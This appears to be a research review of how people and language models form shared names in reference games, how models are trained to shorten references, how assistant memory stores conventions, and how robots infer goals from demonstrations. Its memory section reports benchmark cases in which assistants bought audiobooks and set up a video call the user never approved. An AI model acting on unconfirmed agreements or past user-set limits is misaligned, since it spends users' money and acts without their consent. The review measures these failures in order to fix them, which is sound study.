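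Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were about seven times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. Among the AI agents, an average of 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs, compared with 98.2% in pseudo-pairs. High overlap between AI agents is therefore not evidence that they formed a pact.

The test doesn't rule out pacts between agents. Their turns averaged 59 words, compared with 7 for people, so almost every turn was bound to contain some shared wording. Pseudo-pairs of agents already scored 98%, which left almost no room for real pairs to score higher. When the researchers measured how much wording was shared, instead of whether any was, real pairs of agents scored slightly higher than pseudo-pairs for part of the session. The control was also looser for people. It matched them on the outline of a figure but agents on the exact piece, so two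 people in a pseudo-pair could have been describing pieces of different colours or sizes.

Description lengths are stronger evidence that the agents weren't building on their history. The second time a piece came up, people cut their description by 47%, from 29 words to 15, while the agents cut theirs by 4%, from 72 to 69. The agents had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions after that because a game ended whenever one of them revealed a hidden label. They described each piece fewer than two times on average, compared with about four for people.

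### Why studies disagree about pairs of AI agents

Jones and colleagues report that two copies of GPT-5 form conventions, while Zeng and colleagues found no sign that two copies of GPT-5.2 do. Zhao and Conwell (2025) found worse results than either in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, where pairs of agents stayed at 10–30% accuracy over six rounds. According to *TRACE* (2026), they used five models from before or around the release of GPT-5, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, so the matchers may simply have been poor at recognising tangrams.

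The three 2026 games also differed in ways that affect accuracy whether or not a pair forms conventions.

| | Ten tangrams (Jones) | Twelve baskets (Zeng) | Twenty coloured pieces (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5, high |
| Roles | Alternating | Fixed | Swapped after each success |
| Questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| How the director knew the target | Highlighted | Next in a list of twelve | Highlighted |
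| Feedback | After every choice | After each round of twelve | After every guess |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | 56%, rising to 99% | 92%, falling to 77% | 95% overall, falling later in the session |

The GPT-5 pairs started at 56%, so they had plenty of room to improve. After the first block, the matcher's input included a long description of each figure and the right answer, so it could match later, nearly identical descriptions to the earlier ones. The GPT-5.2 pairs started near the maximum score, so they had little to gain from repetition. They also got their results only at the end of a round, and having to keep track of a list gave them another way to make mistakes.

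The studies agree that pairs of AI agents barely shortened their messages as the game went on without instructions to do so. The studies disagree about whether conventions formed partly because they use different definitions. Jones and colleagues treat rising accuracy and consistent wording as evidence of a convention, even if the wording stays long. Zeng and Wang and their colleagues looked for a pact, which for them involves a short name that depends on the pair's history.

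The GPT-5 pairs fall somewhere between the two. Their accuracy nearly doubled during the game, so they must have learned something. But they may have learned only which figure each description referred to, while the descriptions themselves were ones that any copy of GPT-5 would have written. Jones and colleagues didn't construct pseudo-pairs, so their data don't show whether the descriptions were specific to each pair.

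### What goes wrong between a person and a model

Hua and Artzi suggest that models, unlike people, have no reason to shorten their messages because writing more takes them no effort. This probably explains the long descriptions, and the habit may spread to users, since people also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained models in simulated games to form conventions that made their messages more efficient (*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, 2026). But the difference in effort can't explain why mixed pairs misunderstand each other, because two copies of GPT-5 reached 99% with 56-word descriptions, while mixed pairs lagged even when their descriptions were short.

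Another possibility is that the model ignores what has already worked. People normally keep more of a description after it has succeeded. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in every combination of director and matcher except GPT-5 directing a person. The humanlike prompt restored the pattern, but accuracy remained low, so insensitivity to success is not enough to explain the failure either.

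The check is also hard to interpret because the partners alternated as director, so the previous description of a figure could have been the person's. Low similarity could therefore mean either that GPT-5 abandoned its own successful wording or that it didn't adopt a name that had worked for its partner.

Jones and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people and models see the figures differently. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matcher could accept "the ice skater" because she could see an ice skater in the figure too. If GPT-5 sees a diamond above two triangles, it can repeat the name but can't use it to find the figure. The humanlike prompt would then change how GPT-5 describes a figure without changing what it recognises, which fits the second experiment's result.

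In Zeng and colleagues' follow-up games, different models also had trouble with each other, although there were only one or two games per pairing. GPT-5.2 paired with Gemini 3 Pro started at 83–92% and ended at 50%, and pairings with Claude Opus 4.5 never got above 63%.

### Seeing differently or seeing badly

The third explanation could mean that a model sees tangrams in a coherent but unfamiliar way, or just that it is bad at recognising them. If two copies of GPT-5 had shared a good way of seeing the figures, they should have understood each other immediately. They got only 56% right in the first block, compared with 81% for two people, so poor recognition was probably part of the problem.

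*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Wang and Rambow gave eight models descriptions that people had written for human partners, including descriptions of Hawkins and colleagues' tangrams and Zeng and colleagues' baskets. The models had to find the items described. In some versions they could ask questions, which GPT-5.4 answered in place of the original director. The table shows how far three models were behind the original human matchers in the version of the task where each model did best.

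| Model | Tangrams | Zeng and colleagues' baskets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 points | 21 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 points | 19 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points (not significant) | 8 points |

The comparison is demanding because Wang and Rambow used descriptions only from human pairs who had done well. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to those pairs on tangrams, while GPT-5.5 was far behind. The mixed-pair experiments used GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so some of the problems seen in them may be specific to OpenAI's models of that period. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tangrams when questions were allowed, from 52% with none to 61% with a medium amount.

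Most of the models did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with those written by people. This may be because models share ways of describing things, but GPT-5.4's descriptions may also have been more explicit. Giving both sets to human readers would show whether people also found GPT-5.4's descriptions easier.

Wang and Rambow also tracked three models across four rounds of messages from the same human pairs. The models often improved as the messages became shorter and more settled, though not on every set of pictures. Like Hua and Artzi's listeners, they were following a convention that two people had formed without them. No published experiment appears to pair people with a model newer than GPT-5.2 in a full repeated reference game, so it is unknown whether a model that recognises tangrams nearly as well as people do would also settle on names with them.

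### Who adapts to whom

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had fifteen people each learn some invented words, such as "watopo", and then use them in a game with a language model, Llama 3 70B, to pick out the target from four items. The items varied only in shape, colour and number, and the model received these properties as text, so it did not have to recognise pictures.

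These mixed pairs succeeded about 66% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They did worse than pairs of models and pairs of people, who reached 80% in the last round. Differences in how people and models see can't explain that gap. Mixed pairs still built a working vocabulary, and it was closer to those of human pairs than to those of model pairs. Its words were shorter, and fewer of them stood for several items. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this to mean that the model was the more flexible partner.

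The influence can run the other way in groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe a single tangram for 40 rounds. Some members were agents running Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images. Each round, members met a random partner, wrote their descriptions independently, and then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were.

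| Agents in the group of 24 | Similarity of the final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

In groups with eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' original wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description, even though they had converged on it.

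Each row seems to come from a single group, since the condition with three agents had only three agents in total. Another group of eight agents might have agreed more by chance. The game also rewarded similar wording and never required anyone to pick out a figure, so it doesn't show whether people and agents understood each other's descriptions.

Chen and colleagues repeated the condition with eight agents, with different instructions for the agents. When the researchers told the agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, the group agreed less. When they told the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, agreement didn't change significantly, but the agents had less influence on the ideas in the final description.

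## How models are trained to form and keep conventions

Most language models keep describing familiar things at full length unless their instructions spell out how to shorten a message. Researchers have trained a few models to shorten descriptions unprompted, using preference pairs. Each pair contains two possible continuations of the same conversation, and training makes the model more likely to write the better one. In one of the two main methods, the better continuation shortens phrases the way characters in television scripts do, while in the other it is a short description that a listener understood.

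### Learning from television scripts

People in conversation often introduce something with a full description and later refer to it more briefly. In one script, Frasier first mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and then just "the parade". Starting from this pattern, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, ran 2,000 scripts through a program that identifies which phrases refer to the same thing, and made two kinds of pair from the results.

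| Point in the script | Preferred phrase | Rejected phrase | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parade comes up again | "the parade" | "the Seattle Christmas parade" | 11,106 |
| The parade comes up for the first time | "the Seattle Christmas parade" | "the parade" | 10,135 |

Without the pairs for first mentions, the model might learn to be brief everywhere and say "the parade" to someone who has never heard of it.

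Hua and colleagues also added a marker to the model's vocabulary. The model writes it just before referring to something already mentioned, so it has to classify a thing as new or familiar before generating the words for it. Extra training pairs favour text with the marker in the right place over text that omits it or puts it before a first mention.

The researchers first trained the model to predict only the markers in the scripts, with a penalty for changing its predictions about any other word. Ordinary fine-tuning would have adjusted its predictions for every word, and the model could have picked up much else from the television dialogue.

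The preference pairs come next. Each phrase gets a score, which is positive if training has made the phrase more likely and negative if training has made it less likely:

score = β × ln(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the original model)

loss = σ(score of the rejected phrase) − σ(score of the preferred phrase)

Here β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred phrase's score and reducing the other's. A better-known method, direct preference optimisation, uses a loss that depends only on the gap between the two scores. That loss is the same for a preferred phrase at −1 and a rejected one at −3 as for 0 and −2, so training can end up making both phrases less likely. This tends to happen when the two texts are nearly identical, as they are here. The loss above is −0.22 for scores of −1 and −3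 but −0.38 for 0 and −2, so it favours not lowering the preferred phrase's score.

The researchers tested the trained models as speakers in a word game that was not part of the training, with GPT-4o-mini as the listener. The speaker saw a list of four similar household items and had to describe one without using any of the words on the list. Each item came up six times. Gemma, a small model from Google, shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0. Llama, a similar model from Meta, shortened its messages by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Both introduced fewer new words as the game went on, and their accuracy rose until it was close to that of the untrained versions, which used longer messages. In one game, Gemma first called a kettle "the metal thing with the handle that you put water in" and later called it "the pot".

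People ended at 17.3 characters, but that figure excludes 35.5% of the 200 human speakers. These speakers kept changing their wording, apparently because they thought the rules required it, and Hua and colleagues removed them. Consistent wording is one of the things the study measures, so removing inconsistent speakers makes people look better at forming conventions. Misread rules may not fully explain why people keep changing their wording. Vaduguru and colleagues found the same habit in 9 of 30 people who described photographs and 6 of 12 who described tangrams, and they don't know why.

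Hua and colleagues also had the models complete 481 replies to questions about public services, such as the rules for a car dealer's sign. GPT-4o judged whether the model or the original human writer referred to familiar things more concisely. Gemma did at least as well as the person in 79.1% of judged cases, up from 71.9%, and Llama did so in 75.3%, up from 66.0%. Scores on a test of general ability barely changed.

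Both stages of training seem necessary. Models that learned only by imitating the scripts repeated their first description word for word. When Gemma was trained only on the preference pairs, without the marker, it did slightly better on the public-service replies than with the full method, but its messages in the word game got longer.

The scripts show how people shorten phrases, but not whether a listener understood. This may be why the trained models sometimes wrote messages too vague to identify the item.

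### Rewarding short descriptions that work

Vaduguru and colleagues had two copies of a larger Gemma model, a speaker and a listener, play repeated reference games without scripts. Each game had four pictures and 20 turns. On each turn, the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions and the listener made a guess from each one. The researchers built preference pairs from the results, then added a randomly chosen candidate to the game's history before the next turn. They showed the listener the pictures again in a new order before each guess so it couldn't rely on remembered labels.

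Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog on a sofa and one of the other pictures also shows a brown dog.

| Candidate | Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a brown dog lying on a red sofa next to a cat | 12 | Right |
| B | a brown dog on a red sofa | 7 | Right |
| C | dog on red sofa | 4 | Right |
| D | a brown dog | 3 | Wrong |

Vaduguru and colleagues compared three rules for turning such results into pairs.

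| Rule | Resulting pairs, with the preferred candidate first |
|---|---|
| Success alone: prefer a right guess to a wrong one | A over D, B over D, C over D |
| Cost alone: prefer fewer words | D over A, D over B, D over C, C over A, C over B, B over A |
| Success and cost: prefer the shortest candidate that worked to any that is longer or failed | C over A, C over B, C over D |

Ranking by success alone doesn't separate A, B and C, so it doesn't train the model to be brief. Ranking by brevity alone puts D first, even though D failed. Only the combined rule puts C first.

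The combined rule compares candidates for the same turn and ignores what the speaker said earlier. It can still produce conventions because the listener's input includes the earlier turns. If two of the pictures showed a dog on a red sofa, "dog on red sofa" would often fail in the first round and a longer description would win. Once the listener had learned which picture the speaker describes that way, the short phrase would work and win instead.

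The researchers then tested the trained speaker with human listeners, 65 for photographs and 60 for tangrams. Each person played one game with it and one with a comparison model. With photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over the game, while listeners' accuracy rose by 15% (the figure in the paper's abstract; its introduction gives 16%). With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%.

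By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded 52% faster to the photograph model and 35% faster to the tangram model. The baseline for these percentages is unclear, but at the last repetition the same people were significantly faster with the trained speaker than with either comparison model. Some of the speedup probably comes from shorter reading time, since timing began when the message appeared and short messages take less time to read. People who played with photographs had no clear preference between the models, but those who played with tangrams preferred the trained speaker to an untrained one.

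The model needed both halves of the rule to learn to write short messages that listeners could understand. When trained on success alone, it was more accurate than when trained on both, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. When trained on cost alone, it wrote short messages, but listeners' accuracy was close to chance. The researchers tested this last version only with simulated listeners.

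### When the user is the speaker

In both studies, the model describes an item and the listener only has to pick it out. When someone instructs an assistant, the user usually coins the phrase and the model has to work out what it means. Training a model to shorten its own messages doesn't necessarily make it better at interpreting a user's. The listeners also couldn't question a name or suggest a better one. Hua and colleagues leave to future work the case of a speaker who notices confusion and returns to a fuller description.

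The experiment in *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* comes closer to a user's situation, because a person wrote the messages and the model had to find the picture. The researchers recruited 57 people online and told them that the agent was learning how they talked. The agent was a captioning network that could estimate how likely a given message was for a given picture. After every turn it saw which picture the person had meant, and it adjusted its weights slightly to increase the following quantity:

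ln P(message | target picture) + ln P(target picture | message) − penalty

Increasing the first term makes the person's message a more likely description of the target. Increasing the second makes the target a better match for the message than the other three pictures are. The penalty grows as the network's captions for unrelated pictures differ more from those it produced before the game.

The network also retrained on earlier turns and on the noun phrases within each message. After a success with "two men are sitting on a bench", it learned that "two men" and "a bench" might each refer to the same picture as the full message. This could help it understand a shorter message later.

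The network's accuracy rose from 37% to 93% over six rounds, where guessing would give 25%. To test whether people had just found words the network could already interpret, the researchers ran the recorded messages through a copy that never updated. The copy's accuracy stayed just above chance throughout, so the improvement depended on the network's learning. However, people wrote those messages for a network that was improving, and they might have tried other wordings with one that kept failing.

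The few people who changed their descriptions a lot did worse than those who kept their wording consistent. Rewording after every mistake may give the model less to learn from, but the mistakes could also have caused the rewording.

Learning one person's language this way can damage what the network learned earlier. After a game, accuracy on other sets of pictures fell by 10% without the penalty and by 2% with it. If many people shared one set of weights, each person's private names could also affect everyone else. Current assistants mostly avoid this problem by storing information about each user as text outside the weights.

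### Memory and saved instructions

A pact that exists only in a conversation's history is lost when the user opens a new chat, and users don't always realise this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who began a chat with "i have code that you and i were working on earlier" and pasted in a script. When the model described the code in general terms, the user objected and added details they had expected it to know.

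Assistants now carry such knowledge over in two main ways. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which the user writes, from memory, which ChatGPT builds up from chats, files and connected apps. Memory doesn't keep every detail, and ChatGPT decides which parts are relevant to a response. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves short topics during a chat, and users can read and edit them or tell Claude to "remember this". Each project has a separate memory.

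This kind of memory can store a convention. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who explains once how her team defines its metrics and then sees those definitions used in every quarterly presentation.

Users write custom instructions themselves, while the model writes automatic memory entries based on its interpretation of the conversation. Suppose a user calls her weekly update "the Monday note", meaning two sentences to her team with no greeting. A custom instruction would keep that definition in her own words, but automatic memory might record only "prefers brief updates". That entry loses the name and could also make her reports to clients too short. She can correct it only if she notices it.

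Remembered wording can also reach other users. OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

### What memory loses and misapplies

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's rate of following users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and its recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Researchers' benchmarks from 2026 test the abilities a model needs to remember a private name, such as "the Monday note", from one conversation to the next. The model has to record the name's meaning, find it again when it matters, and apply it only in the situations the user had in mind. The benchmarks don't directly check whether the model remembers such names.

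Recording memories appears to be the weakest step. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses long series of artificial conversations in which an assistant gradually learns how to work with one user. When 20 models were given the right memories, they answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memories, the average fell to 48% for models with downloadable weights and 57% for the others. The model that was best at recording wrote down only 24% of the entries that annotators thought worth keeping. Not all of the missing entries mattered, though, since Kimi K3 recorded under 19% and still answered 75% of the questions correctly.

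When a system compresses old conversations, it is especially likely to lose details the user mentioned only once. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tested this for assistants that run on a person's own device, where space is limited. An allergy mentioned in passing survived compression 0–1% of the time, compared with 97% when the assistant kept everything. Earlier tests had shown much better results because the system had access to the later question while deciding what to discard. A private name that a user explains once and doesn't use again for a month could be lost in the same way.

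Memory can also record an agreement that the user never made. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user is free. Each scenario has one version in which the user agrees and one in which she changes the subject. When an invitation arrives months later, the assistant should accept it in the first version and ask the user first in the second. Even with the complete history in their input, four small models got both versions right in only 3–14% of scenarios. The best result with any of the four memory systems tested was 23%.

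In one case, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors, but the user ignored this and asked when her passport expired. The memory system still saved that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. In two complete personal agents, 86–100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user.

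Another system stored the relevant exchange but failed to find it later, because it searched for memories that resembled the new request. That request was about invitations, which a reply such as "perfect, make that the default" doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the assistant's proposals to one system's memory without noting whether the user had accepted them. A model then carried out proposals the user had ignored 53% of the time, up from 26%.

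The benchmark counts a change of subject as no agreement, a stricter standard than people use in ordinary conversation. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, a listener can accept a description by letting the talk continue. That works for naming a tangram, because a misunderstanding soon leads to a wrong choice. But letting the talk continue is a poor basis for permission to send messages or spend money months later. Two annotators agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 88% of the time. Real conversations are less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues estimate that users in the WildChat logs accept 41% of assistants' proposals only implicitly and don't take up another 24%.

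A model may also apply a real agreement too widely. In one scenario, the user accepts video calls "with Leah only". Three of the four models then set up a video call with her editor, Priya, although the restriction was in their input. The best model handled both the permitted and the excluded situation correctly in 43% of such scenarios.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models let memories intrude on unrelated subjects. The median failure rate for 18 models was 53%, compared with 16.5% on requests where the models should have used a memory. The 53% overstates how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any one of three responses was affected. Failures were common when a request repeated a phrase from an unrelated memory. For example, if a user has defined "short summary" for work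 emails, a model could wrongly apply that definition when she asks for a short summary of a novel.

Filtering memories by their similarity to the request can keep out unrelated memories, but it also removes useful ones. As Pulipaka and colleagues made the filter stricter, intrusions fell from 50% to zero, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Better judgement by the model may help more. Claude Opus 4.5 let unrelated memories intrude in 18% of cases and missed useful ones in 2%.

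Chen and colleagues improved their results by keeping a separate record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The assistant had to check this record before taking any consequential action. With the full history available, the share of scenarios in which it treated both accepted and ignored proposals correctly rose from 6% to 56% for one model and from 13% to 49% for another.

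A user can do something similar by writing the definition and its limits into her custom instructions, for example, that "the Monday note" is two sentences and for her team only. Her exact words also matter if she changes assistants. Anthropic's suggested prompt for exporting memories from another service includes an instruction to preserve the user's words verbatim where possible, so the name and its definition are more likely to transfer together.

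## Demonstrations chosen for what the learner will infer

A user can also show a model what she wants instead of describing it. She might paste two old summaries into a prompt, or guide a robot's arm through a task. But a demonstration can fit several different goals. If both summaries are two sentences long and about sales, the model has to infer whether she cares about the length, the subject or both. If she cares about the length, she could choose one summary about sales and one about hiring, so that the length is the most obvious thing they have in common.

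A literal demonstrator does the task well, while a pedagogic demonstrator chooses actions that will teach the learner the goal, even if other actions would do the task just as well or slightly better. The best way to demonstrate depends on how the learner interprets actions, which in turn should depend on how the person demonstrates. Most research on this problem uses robots or simple grid games, where researchers can list the possible goals and actions.

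### Inferring a goal from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. The learner starts with a set of possible goals and estimates how likely a person with each goal would be to act as this person did. Bayes' rule turns those estimates into beliefs about the goal:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

Here P(goal) is the learner's belief before it sees the action, and P(action) is the probability of the action averaged over all goals.

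Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on grass. Suppose the robot watches a person go to a gate. She can take a short path across the lawn or a detour along the pavement. With goal 1, she only wants to reach the gate and takes each route half the time. With goal 2, she also wants to protect the grass, and takes the detour 90% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the robot starts out thinking that the two goals are equally likely. If it treats her as a literal demonstrator and she takes the detour, its belief in goal 2 becomes:

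0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

The detour is weak evidence because people with goal 1 often take it too. Someone with goal 1 who knew that the robot was learning could help by usually crossing the lawn. Suppose that she then takes the detour only a tenth of the time. If the robot knows that it is watching a teacher, its belief in goal 2 after a detour becomes:

0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

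A person with goal 2 behaves the same way in both cases. Her detour is clearer evidence of her goal in the second case because a teacher with goal 1 would probably have avoided it.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this idea into a model of how people teach. The probability that a teacher chooses a demonstration is proportional to:

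P(goal | demonstration)^α

P(goal | demonstration) is the belief that a learner would form if it took the demonstrator to be literal. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstrations. At α = 0 she picks one at random. In the lawn example, α = 1 would cut the share of detours under goal 1 from 50% to 30%, and α = 2.6 would cut it to about 10%. (The higher value would also raise the share under goal 2 to 97%, but the example keeps it at 90% for simplicity.)

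The researchers tested the model with two online experiments, each with about 60 people. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals, knowing which one held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their route.

One goal was up and to the right, and another was in the lower right corner. Someone who moves right first could be heading for either, but someone who moves up first is probably not heading for the lower one. The model predicted that teachers would prefer the clearer route to two of the three goals. For each of these two goals, people demonstrating the task took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. The demonstrators did this even though their arrival would have revealed the goal anyway.

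In the second experiment, the grid had tiles in three colours. Some colours were safe, while stepping on the others lost points. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it took detours across several safe colours and sometimes moved back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. The extra steps on safe tiles didn't lower their scores. People might teach less if teaching had a downside for them.

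Ho and colleagues also gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The algorithm inferred the tiles' values more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the routes of people who were just doing the task, so a learner can benefit from teaching without recognising it as teaching.

The participants believed their partner was another person and received no feedback on what the partner learned, so they were adapting to the learner they expected and had no chance to correct their expectations. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that this kind of demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. An observer without that understanding might see a loop over safe tiles as a mistake.

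### What a wrong assumption costs

The robot in the lawn example can mistake a teacher for a literal person, or vice versa. Either mistake affects the robot's confidence but not its best guess, which is goal 2 after a detour and goal 1 after the short path. Its confidence matters if it can ask a question before acting.

Suppose the robot loses 2 points for asking and 10 for acting on the wrong goal. It should then ask unless it is at least 80% confident. The table shows what it does and the average points lost, with its confidence in brackets.

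| The person is | The robot assumes she is | After a detour | After the short path | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | Acts (0.90) | Acts (0.90) | 1.0 |
| Teaching | Literal | Asks (0.64) | Acts (0.83) | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | Asks (0.64) | Acts (0.83) | 1.9 |
| Literal | Teaching | Acts (0.90) | Acts (0.90) | 3.0 |

When the robot treats a teacher as a literal person, it asks questions that she has mostly answered already, which adds 0.5 to the average cost. Treating a literal person as a teacher adds 1.1. A robot making this second mistake is 90% confident in goal 2 after a detour and acts without asking, but it is right only 64% of the time.

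### Each side reasoning about the other

In the examples so far, the person's aim is to teach the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which teaching is useful only as a means to another goal. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. She has a reason to teach the robot, and it has a reason to learn, because a robot that knows more about her preferences will earn more reward for both of them.

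In the main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*. She first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

| Her demonstration | Its value to her | What the robot then makes | Its value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
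| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

A literal demonstrator would make two staples. The robot would infer only that she prefers staples, which on average implies a much stronger preference than she has, so it would make only staples. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's. With the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), while a literal demonstrator would do so only when *θ* is exactly 0.5.

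Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that aren't the best way to do the task, even if the robot assumes the demonstrations are optimal. In simulations of a navigation task, the robot learned best when it expected a moderately imperfect demonstrator. If it expected a perfect one, many different preferences led to the same best route, so the person couldn't signal which one she had.

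The best pair of strategies assumes that the person and the robot can coordinate before they start. The paper leaves open how they would find such strategies if they couldn't coordinate first.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved a version of the game with a less idealised person, who usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. She considers how each action will change the robot's beliefs. The robot is "pragmatic", meaning that it assumes she does this when it interprets her actions. The solution is an equilibrium in which her way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them are each suited to the other.

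In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. She waits on her second turn. A robot that treats her as literal doesn't work out that she wants soup, but the pragmatic robot does, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. Her actions are the same in both cases, and only the robot's interpretation differs.

With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person, the pair made the right meal 97% of the time when each reasoned about the other. They succeeded 46% of the time when the person ignored what the robot would infer and the robot assumed she was doing so. With a very erratic person, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. These simulated people behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot's model predicted, which real users won't do.

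Reasoning about each other also doesn't guarantee a single answer. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a blue button could mean "pick up the blue object" or "pick up the red object", and either meaning could become the convention if both sides expect it.

### Which mistake is safer

Milli and Dragan asked which assumption a robot should make if its designer doesn't know how people will behave. They call a robot literal if it assumes that the person is literal, and pedagogic if it assumes that she is teaching. They prove that in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff *U*:

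*U*(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ *U*(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ *U*(literal person, literal robot) ≥ *U*(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with her.
2. The pedagogic person teaches with the literal robot in mind, so by definition she does at least as well with it as the literal person does.
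3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with her.

The four costs in the lawn example follow this order. Treating a literal person as a teacher gives the worst result, so assuming the person is literal is safer in the worst case.

Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach, so the theorem doesn't show that the literal robot does. In the lawn example, the literal robot's average penalty is between 1.5 and 1.9, while the pedagogic robot's is between 1.0 and 3.0. The pedagogic robot would do better if more than about 69% of people were teaching. Different penalties for asking and for mistakes would change this threshold.

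Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes that people had taken in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot learning from literal people did significantly worse than a literal robot learning from teachers. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people had been trying to teach, though not significantly. The theorem predicts that the pedagogic robot would do better in that case.

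The theorem assumes that the pedagogic robot has a correct model of how teachers behave, but real teachers didn't match the model. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When the researchers simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

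Milli and Dragan tried a more realistic model of teachers that mixed literal and pedagogic choices. It predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. They prove that a model can get better at predicting actions while getting worse at inferring goals.

The lawn example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is badly wrong about which side of a tree people pass when they cross the lawn. If the side they choose has nothing to do with their goal, this error hurts the model's predictions but not its inferences about the goal. A smaller error about how often people with goal 1 use the pavement would hurt its predictions less, but it would change what the robot infers from every detour.

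Other work suggests that learners can benefit from expecting to be taught. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, studied how people use example strings to teach regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The examples fell into clusters that could make learning much easier. In a proof of concept, a learner did better when it used a model of this kind of teaching. Developers should still check that assuming people teach improves the learner's inferences, because a good fit to people's behaviour isn't enough.

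### Teaching a robot that gives signs of learning

Milli and Dragan suggest that making robots easier to teach may be better than giving them more elaborate models of their teachers. People can adjust their demonstrations if they can see what the robot has learned. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), 16 people taught a robot long tasks by demonstrating them and marking key points along the way. They could then have the robot perform part of the task and give a new demonstration from there.

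One participant skipped several key points. When the robot ran the task, it strayed too far from the expected path, so the participant asked for a reset. On the next attempt, they let the robot run only as far as the second key point and demonstrated the rest again.

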